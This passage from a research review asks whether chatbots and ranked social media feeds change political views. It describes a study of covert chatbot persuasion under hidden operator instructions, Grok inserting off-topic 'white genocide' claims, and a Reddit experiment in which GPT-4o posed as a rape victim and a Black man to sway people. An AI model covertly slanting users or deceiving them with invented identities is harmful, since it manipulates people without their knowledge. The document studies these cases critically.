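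Refusal also has a drawback, because some conspiracies are real. A model that always argued against anything labeled a conspiracy theory would mislead people about the true ones, and a company that trains a model to refuse must first decide which theories are false. That decision is difficult for the origin of COVID-19, a common topic in these experiments. A better rule might be to let a model argue for an unpopular theory but require it to include the strongest evidence against that theory, which would also make paltering harder. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did not test such a rule.

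The optimists are therefore right that chatbots can correct false beliefs, but whether chatbots do so depends on the people who build and instruct them. The UK trials are reassuring about three companies' models with ordinary instructions. They do not show what would happen if the owner of a popular chatbot wanted its users to believe something false.

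## Do the experimental effects survive in ordinary use?

The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience and can change what the chatbot argues by rewriting its instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. These remarks were easy to notice because they were off topic, but a chatbot that added a sentence or two only where they fitted would be harder to catch. Experiments that pay people to discuss a set topic cannot show how well such brief additions would persuade users.

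In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla of Columbia and Yale tested this kind of stealth persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* compares it with a single overt conversation, using people from the same sample.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a chatbot platform built for the study. The platform ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. In total, 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand of those invited. They were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

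For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do everyday tasks on the platform, such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The team then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone whether or not they work.
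- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The stealth chatbot could bring up basic income at most once in a conversation, and only where it fitted. The researchers chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and AI. Every participant earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

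| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The stealth effect barely passed the team's planned test for statistical significance, and the one-point shift in the hypothetical vote was well within the margin of error. The effect showed no sign of growing across the weekly surveys. On the five-point scale, it was about as large as a single campaign advert's effect on a candidate's favourability in Coppock and colleagues' experiments.

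### Why low reach explains only part of the gap

The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Over the eight weeks, 60% of the group saw at least one mention. That figure would have been lower if the team had not changed the platform partway through to encourage talk about the economy. Some of the mentions were too hedged to count as arguments for the intended side. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the share who saw at least one real argument by 51 percentage points.

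The average of 0.034 SD therefore includes many people who never saw an argument and could not have responded to one. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided by the difference in exposure:

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Calculated from unrounded figures, the result is 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions changed people's views only through conversations that argued the intended side. If the hedged mentions also changed people's views a little, the true effect of a full argument would be smaller.

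The overt conversation had more than ten times the effect of stealth persuasion, and low reach explains only part of that difference. If people who met an argument had moved as far as those who had the overt conversation, the average for the stealth group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD, about five times what the researchers found. Reach therefore accounts for a factor of two, and a weaker effect on the people reached accounts for a factor of more than five.

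Greater exposure did not increase persuasion either. The researchers used the first four weeks of conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

The stealth conversations probably had a smaller effect partly because they said less about basic income. The sentences that named it totalled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in a typical overt one. Timing probably matters too, because participants rated their views minutes after the overt conversation but often days or weeks after a stealth one. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. Among those with an opening within seven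 days, it was 0.087 SD. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, and even the larger estimate is two-fifths of the overt effect.

The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. A pilot on the platform also found that a hidden slant can work when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly instructed it either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved people 0.17 SD further toward the view that social media is beneficial than the balanced version did. That is half the effect of the overt conversation about basic income and five times the effect of the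 stealth campaign, though the topics differ.

### What users noticed

Participants were not told which version they had, but the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.12 SD more biased than the control group did, and 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change.

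The overt conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.28 and 1.55 SD. Stealth persuasion therefore aroused about a tenth as much suspicion as overt persuasion and changed views about a tenth as much. The estimates are too rough for a close comparison, but nothing in them suggests that secrecy let the chatbot persuade more for a given amount of suspicion. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more people but also make more of them suspicious. It would also leave evidence that outside auditors could find by asking the chatbot the same questions every week and checking whether its answers changed.

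Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla list several features of their study that made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Basic income is not a strongly partisan issue, participants had to keep using the chatbot to earn their money, and the platform steered them towards economic topics. They also list features that may have led the study to underestimate what a determined company could do. The instructions called for restraint, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants used the chatbot for only four weeks, whereas some people have used ChatGPT for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which could have made them wary.

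The experiment is good evidence that a brief aside has little effect, even when repeated. It does not test what happens when users raise the political question themselves, so it matters how often they do.

### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September 2026. According to its report, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. About 0.002% broke the company's rules on election misuse.

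Anthropic gets these figures by having Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one, so they depend on Claude's reading. But the results were similar on the platform used in the basic-income experiment, where a search for election terms and candidates' names found that 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms.

Even if only a small share of conversations are about elections, many people can have one. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week, each with a 0.51% chance of being about elections. The chance of at least one election conversation in eight weeks is 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰, or about 34%. The true share of users is probably lower, because people who follow politics ask about it repeatedly. Still, the calculation shows how elections can be a rare topic even though a third of British chatbot users in Luettgau and colleagues' survey said they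 had used one to look up politics or current affairs.

Political use also rises sharply just before a vote. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, around ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. That figure is not directly comparable, because it covers several weeks and includes businesses' use of the models.

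Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a separate analysis of the company's usage data, found the same. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in obscure contests, such as those for judges and ballot measures. Voters have the least information about these contests, and both canvassers and chatbots have changed opinions most in them. If a chatbot gave a slanted answer, it would be answering a direct question, perhaps hours before the person voted.

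### How long the effects last

Timing matters because the effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited everyone from their contests between AI and expert persuaders to take a follow-up survey. Of those who had discussed British policies, 2,782 rated their views again 5 to 10 months after the conversation. AI had originally shifted this group's views by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained (interval 0.4 to 3.3).

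| Persuader and topic | Effect at first | Effect later | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |
| Human persuaders, British policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | 5–10 months |
| Chatbot or video, college fees for immigrants | about 13 points | about 5 points | 5 weeks |
| Slanted chatbot, social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 3 weeks |
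| Slanted chatbot, social media | 0.17 SD | 0.03 SD, not distinguishable from zero | 9 weeks |
| Debunking chatbot, conspiracy theories | 16.8 points | no measurable fading | 2 months |

The effect on giving disappeared too. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and could again donate part of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation.

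Conspiracy beliefs are the exception in the table. Perhaps people who have begun to doubt a conspiracy theory seldom hear new arguments for it, whereas people regularly see news about immigration or taxes that moves them back towards their old views. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of belief.

The team had not planned the follow-up in advance, and about a third of the original participants did not return. But return rates were similar for people who had talked to AI and to humans, so dropout is unlikely to explain AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points. The effect also lasted for months, which makes it less likely that participants had just told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

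At the follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect. The difference is too uncertain to show that AI's effects last longer, but it gives no support to the idea that the AI's long, rapid replies worked mainly by leaving people no time to think of objections. If they had, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'.

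Before an election, a conversation in the final week could matter much more than one in the spring. Regular conversations might also sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Nobody has tested this with overt persuasion, and the weekly surveys in the basic-income experiment found no build-up from covert persuasion.

### Campaign texts and AI-made adverts

In the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used language models to hold text conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives the model approved material and instructions for engaging people. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia, used the method even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI". He wanted voters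 to feel that somebody was listening to them.

Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign responded, and that 10–20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Some of those conversations may have included long pauses. At these rates, a campaign that targeted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If everyone who replied became 5 percentage points more likely to vote for the candidate, the campaign would gain 85 votes.

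The reply rate is of the same order as the 0.9% who took up Chen and colleagues' $1 offer to talk to a chatbot, which supports the view that recruiting an audience is the hard part. There is no comparable figure for texts written by volunteers, so we cannot tell whether AI texts work better or worse. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the business expect AI to revolutionize campaigns by answering voters' questions and collecting their concerns, while others consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve.

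*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total of about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 AI-made adverts by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they were AI-made.

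Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents most often imitated in deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos of real people), won the Texas Senate race. However, an AI-made advert may cost less to produce, but it cannot answer a viewer's objections, so its failure would be weak evidence about whether AI can persuade people in conversation.

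### What election results can and cannot show

Tadepalli argues more broadly from the results that if AI messages had changed many minds, the side that used them most should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Republicans ran most of the AI-made adverts, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out one of the size that researchers expect from adverts. A late swing of ten points towards the Republicans would have been hard to miss. If the AI-made adverts had gained Republicans only 0.1 points, the polls would have missed by 4.0 points instead of 4.1, and nobody could tell the difference. Polls taken in October would also already include people whom an advert had persuaded in September, so the polling error would not reveal that effect.

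Comparing places with many AI adverts to places with few doesn't isolate the adverts' effect. Campaigns spend most where they expect a close race or fear losing, and those places also differ in their candidates, their other advertising and the opposing campaign's efforts. For the same reason, if the Republicans had won, their victory would not have been evidence that AI caused it. To isolate the effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters or districts received the adverts.

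### Influence operations and the Reddit experiment

Propagandists in Russia, China and Iran have also used ChatGPT in covert operations, which OpenAI has reported on since 2024. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

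These reports are weak evidence about the most dangerous operations. They cover only operations that OpenAI detected, and one that blended in well would be less likely to appear. An operator could also run a downloaded model that no company monitors. The reports do support the narrower point that fluent text does not attract an audience by itself.

An experiment on Reddit avoided that difficulty by using a forum that already had an audience. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post replies on r/ChangeMyView, where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, reports that the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. GPT-4o had ranked at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's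 own test, in which contractors rated the quality of arguments written for the same kind of discussion.

The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash and did not publish it. Forum users had not agreed to take part and did not know they were talking to a machine. The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Whatever the results showed, the researchers seriously breached research ethics by using lies about abuse and race to persuade people who had opened their views to argument in good faith.

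Linch argues that the deception also makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. Linch has a point, but the false identities make it impossible to tell whether the arguments or the invented experiences changed readers' minds, and changing minds with invented experiences would be manipulation rather than persuasion. The readers were also unusual, since they had come to the forum to have their views challenged. The result suggests that AI can be very persuasive to a willing audience outside a paid survey, but it deserves much less weight than the basic-income experiment because the study wasn't published.

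### Whether the effects will grow

Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects than to the laboratory results, with moderate uncertainty. Linch's best guess is that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. This is compatible with the results of the contests with champion debaters, because Linch is rating a much broader skill that includes building relationships, holding attention and moving crowds. A system could be mediocre at those things even if it beat every debater at typed argument.

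Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the world. One reason, besides the problem of attention, is that people in experiments trust the AI by default, while real campaigns face more hostile conditions. The claim covers only direct messages and leaves out cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

Others expect the effects to grow with use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla accept that opportunities for persuasion may increase as people rely on chatbots more in daily life and for election questions. The Election Day figures fit that expectation. But more use does not necessarily mean more persuasion. Most of the Election Day conversations were requests for information, and an accurate answer may change a vote without anyone having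 tried to influence it.

The sceptics have the stronger case about outsiders who must find an audience. Neither the text messages nor the known influence operations show much success, and cheaper or more capable models will not make people reply. Their evidence is much less relevant to the owner of a chatbot that people already consult. The basic-income experiment covers that case, but only for asides that the chatbot had to bring up unprompted. The social-media pilot suggests that a slant is several times more effective when the user is already discussing the subject.

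Campaigns could settle the first dispute fairly cheaply by randomly assigning voters on a list to receive AI texts, texts from volunteers or no texts, then surveying all three groups, including people who never replied to the texts. Counting only those who replied would repeat the main weakness of the laboratory studies.

Settling the second dispute would require a longer experiment on a chatbot that people already use. Researchers would get users' consent, randomly vary how the chatbot answered the political questions they chose to ask, and measure their opinions over many months. Slanting answers about a real election could change its result, so the topics should include obscure policies that are not on any ballot. With the same precision per participant as the basic-income experiment, about 5,600 people would need to finish the study for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting an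 effect of 0.034 SD. That is more than twice as many as finished the basic-income experiment.

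## Do ranked feeds narrow what people see and change their views?

Researchers can test feeds more directly than chatbots because people already scroll through feeds every day. Most of the large experiments that randomly changed people's feeds come from a project academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

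The project's two best-known experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. The data came from more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the media writer Mathew Ingram.

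People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uvicil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. So Facebook's ranking had narrowed feeds in one respect while keeping out some unreliable material. Over the three months, the change of feed had no significant effect on people's political knowledge, how polarized their views were, or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one).

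In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the feed ranked but moved down all content from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that a Meta classifier placed on the user's side of politics. Among the 23,377 participants, like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The share from sources on the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources with no clear leaning replaced more of the like-minded content.

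The researchers chose eight measures of attitudes in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. In the eighth, which was less precise, people's votes and views of candidates appeared to match their ideology slightly more (0.056 SD), the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

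The treated group saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, but few of those posts concerned politics. For the median Facebook user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed. If the same share applied to the 51 removed posts, the treated group saw three or four fewer political posts a day. They also watched television and talked to their friends. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and they note that adding more might have had a larger effect.

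Removing other material had no detectable effect on attitudes either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* studied 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political adverts for six weeks. It found no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization or turnout. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such material.

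The change to people's feeds was again small. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, points out in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice, so misleading posts that they never flagged stayed in the feed.

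### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Halfway through the experiments, Meta changed the feed the researchers were using as their baseline. Around the November election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) examined a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period.

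Bagchi and colleagues mainly challenged the finding that Facebook's ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of content from these sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary measures may have caused a considerable part of this difference, and that readers could wrongly credit it to Facebook's everyday algorithm.

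A rough calculation suggests that the measures do not explain the whole difference between the feeds. Even if theyLowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% for all three months and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed without them would still have had about 22% less than the chronological feed (1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.76). The measures covered only part of the experiment, which would make the correction smaller. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so their figures cannot be combined exactly.

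The effect on the findings about attitudes is harder to work out. The control group had an unusually clean feed, so the experiment could have missed harm caused by Facebook's normal ranking, and nobody can go back and make the comparison with that ranking now. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures, and that the researchers depended on Meta's own classifiers and data. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over what they published, but the project's independent observer described the arrangement as "independence by permission", according to UTS.

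### What the Meta experiments could have missed

"No measurable effect" means no effect larger than the margin of error. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) puts that margin at about 0.03 standard deviations (SD) for affective polarization in the Meta feed experiments. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, so an effect too small for the experiments to detect would be less than 3% of that growth.

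Cunningham argues that the total effect of social media could still be much larger. Participants in the experiments answered the survey an average of about six weeks after their feeds were changed, while their friends and family kept their usual feeds. But people have used social media for years, and they also hear about posts from one another. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect is 10 or 20 times the effect in such an experiment. If the experiments missed an effect of 0.03 SD, the total effect would then be 0.3 to 0.6 SD.

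This multiplier is a guess, and Cunningham does not think that social media caused most of the growth in polarization. Polarization began growing about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries with the same platforms show no consistent rise. The Meta experiments are therefore good evidence that a few months of different ranking on Facebook would not have made American politics less polarized, but poor evidence about what years of ranking had already done.

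### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so outside researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users that summer, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the study.

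Before the experiment, 24% of them had been using the chronological feed and 76% the ranked one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started with the ranked one.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
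|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Lack of a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |

The first row is an average share of each person's priorities, while the other two are shares of people. None of the effects of switching the algorithm off was distinguishable from zero. Switching it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions on policy and current events. Switching it on did not change which party people supported or affective polarization.

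The intervals for single questions are wide because the switch-on group was fairly small, and several nearly reach zero. The combined index is better evidence because it doesn't depend on picking out the questions whose answers changed most. The lack of an effect from switching off is even better supported. The estimate on the same index was 0.017 SD, and its reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 that would fully reverse the effect of switching on.

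### Why switching off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Of the switch-on participants who shared their account names, those given the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow any conservative account, especially conservative activists. Posts from those accounts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. By the end of the study, conservative accounts' share of a chronological feed would have been 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm.

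If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments tested the wrong change. Nearly all their participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and a chronological feed would still have shown them the accounts they had found that way. People who leave a platform lose those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization. But Cunningham found that the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant without one question, which asked how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party. Quitting also had no significant effect on affective polarization, so the experiment only weakly supports the explanation.

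The evidence that the algorithm's effects persist is also indirect, because nobody in the X experiment had it switched on and then off again. The evidence comes from comparing two groups, one of which had chosen a chronological feed. People in that group were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who want control over their feed might also react differently to losing that control. A direct test would be to switch the algorithm on for a few months, then off for a random half of the people, and see whether their opinions moved back.

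The result also comes from one platform in one summer, a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, though the sample was too small to be sure. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, like Gregor Wiedemann, attributes the tilt to engagement rather than a built-in political preference. If they are right, the same kind of ranking could push opinion to the left in another country or year.

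### Moving hostile posts up or down

Some researchers have changed which posts the ranking favours instead of switching it off. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

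After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more for others. A week later, people who had seen fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a 100-degree scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Most participants had noticed no change, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

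The two experiments moved feelings towards the other party in opposite directions by similar amounts, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would seem from either interval alone. But the sample included only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Anger and sadness changed while people scrolled, but the final survey found no lasting difference in either. The researchers did not check whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted beyond the day after the study.

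In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual ranking or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from varied sources, posts that both parties would value, or posts that broke political stereotypes.

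Together the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Support for political violence, news knowledge and well-being did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a platform that makes its ranking less hostile won't necessarily lose its audience.

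The result on polarization barely passed the usual test for significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Even if none of the ten had changed, there would have been a fair chance of at least one passing the test. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely. The researchers who tested the ten outcomes expect that a platform could achieve more, because their extension did not work in phone apps and could not change what anyone else posted.

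### Whether feeds narrow what people see

Studies disagree about filter bubbles partly because they count different things. Nyhan and colleagues measured the feeds of all adult Facebook users in the United States over three months of 2020, and the same data can support opposite headlines:

| What counts as a bubble | Result |
|---|---|
| Like-minded sources supply most of the median user's feed | Yes, just (50.4%) |
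| Like-minded sources supply more than three-quarters of the feed | True of 20.6% of users |
| Like-minded sources supply more than three-quarters of the political posts | True of 29% of users |
| Sources on the other side supply less than a quarter of the feed | True of 67.8% of users |

These figures don't show what caused the pattern. Friends tend to have similar politics offline too, and a chronological feed would reflect that. The figures are also based on who posted each item, so a conservative friend's holiday photo counts as conservative content. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports significant ideological segregation in political news on Facebook. Segregation measures how much people's feeds differ, not how one-sided each feed is.

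In Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, the ranked feed showed both Democrats and the combined group of Republicans and independents a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed did. The share of political posts that were conservative rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. A filter bubble would have lowered the share for Democrats, so the ranking did not confine people to their own side's views, although it did favour activists from each group's own side.

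*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar tilt more recently. X's ranked feed showed both left- and right-leaning users more right-leaning content than the feed of followed accounts did. It didn't boost left-leaning content even for left-leaning users, and it showed right-leaning users 17% less of it. The tilt predates Musk's ownership. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes an earlier study of Twitter, which found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries.

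X's ranking narrowed the range of sources more clearly than the range of viewpoints. News organizations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked ones. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment's share rose the most.

Records of what people watched contradict the claim that YouTube's algorithm drives radicalization, according to the TikTok audit. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) attributes fears that YouTube leads people step by step to extreme videos partly to audits that traced paths through its recommended channels. Such paths don't show whether viewers follow them. A later study used "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that help separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. Gauthier and colleagues list it among several studies of YouTube and Google search that found little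 evidence of filter bubbles.

The search studies suggest that Eli Pariser's two friends, who got different results for "BP", were not typical. But Gauthier and colleagues also cite research showing that the order of results can influence political beliefs, so an order that favoured one candidate could influence users even if they all saw the same page.

An audit's result can also depend on whether researchers average across posts or accounts. Suppose an audit collects 1,000 posts from 50 right-wing accounts, and all the posts would get equal views without ranking. One account wrote 300 of the posts, and ranking triples their views but changes nothing else. Views then rise by 60% for the average post, but by only 4% if researchers average the changes across accounts. The average across posts describes what users see, while the average across accounts describes how the platform treats a typical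 author.

Together, the studies give little support to the idea that personalization cuts most people off from opposing views. Friends and followed accounts probably contribute more to one-sided feeds than ranking does. But on X, the algorithm also influenced whom people followed, so an audit that treats followed accounts as the user's own choice would wrongly attribute some of the algorithm's effect to a self-chosen echo chamber.

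### Whether ranking changes people's views

The experiments on attitudes conflict less than their headlines suggest:

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time | Effect on affective polarization | Effect on other political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content, Facebook | 3 months | Not detectable | Not detectable |
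| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, X | 7 weeks | Not detectable | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, X | 7 weeks | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added, X | 7 days | About 2 degrees towards the other party, in either direction | Not part of the main results |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Up to 6 months | 0.027 SD lower | No change in support for political violence |

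The reduction that Stray and colleagues found is slightly smaller than the margin of error that Cunningham gives for the Meta experiments, so Meta's researchers could have missed an effect of that size. The shift that Piccardi and colleagues found is small, at two degrees out of a hundred, though they compare it with about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party.

The effect also depends on what changes in the feed. Replacing like-minded friends with neutral ones removed few political arguments, whereas the experiment on hostile posts targeted the material most likely to cause hostility. Switching on X's algorithm gave people new political sources and changed their views on current events, but not their party loyalty. A feed can probably influence opinions about a criminal investigation or a foreign leader more easily than party loyalty, because those opinions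 are newer and depend more on recent news.

Ranking can therefore change some political opinions within weeks, at least on X, and can make people feel slightly warmer or colder towards their opponents. The evidence that it changes opinions comes from a single experiment, which moved only about 600 people to the ranked feed. Nobody has yet repeated it on another platform, and CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) warns that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. These results fall well short of showing that feeds have transformed people's politics, but they don't support the claim that ranking makes no difference either.

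## Do chatbots narrow what their users see?

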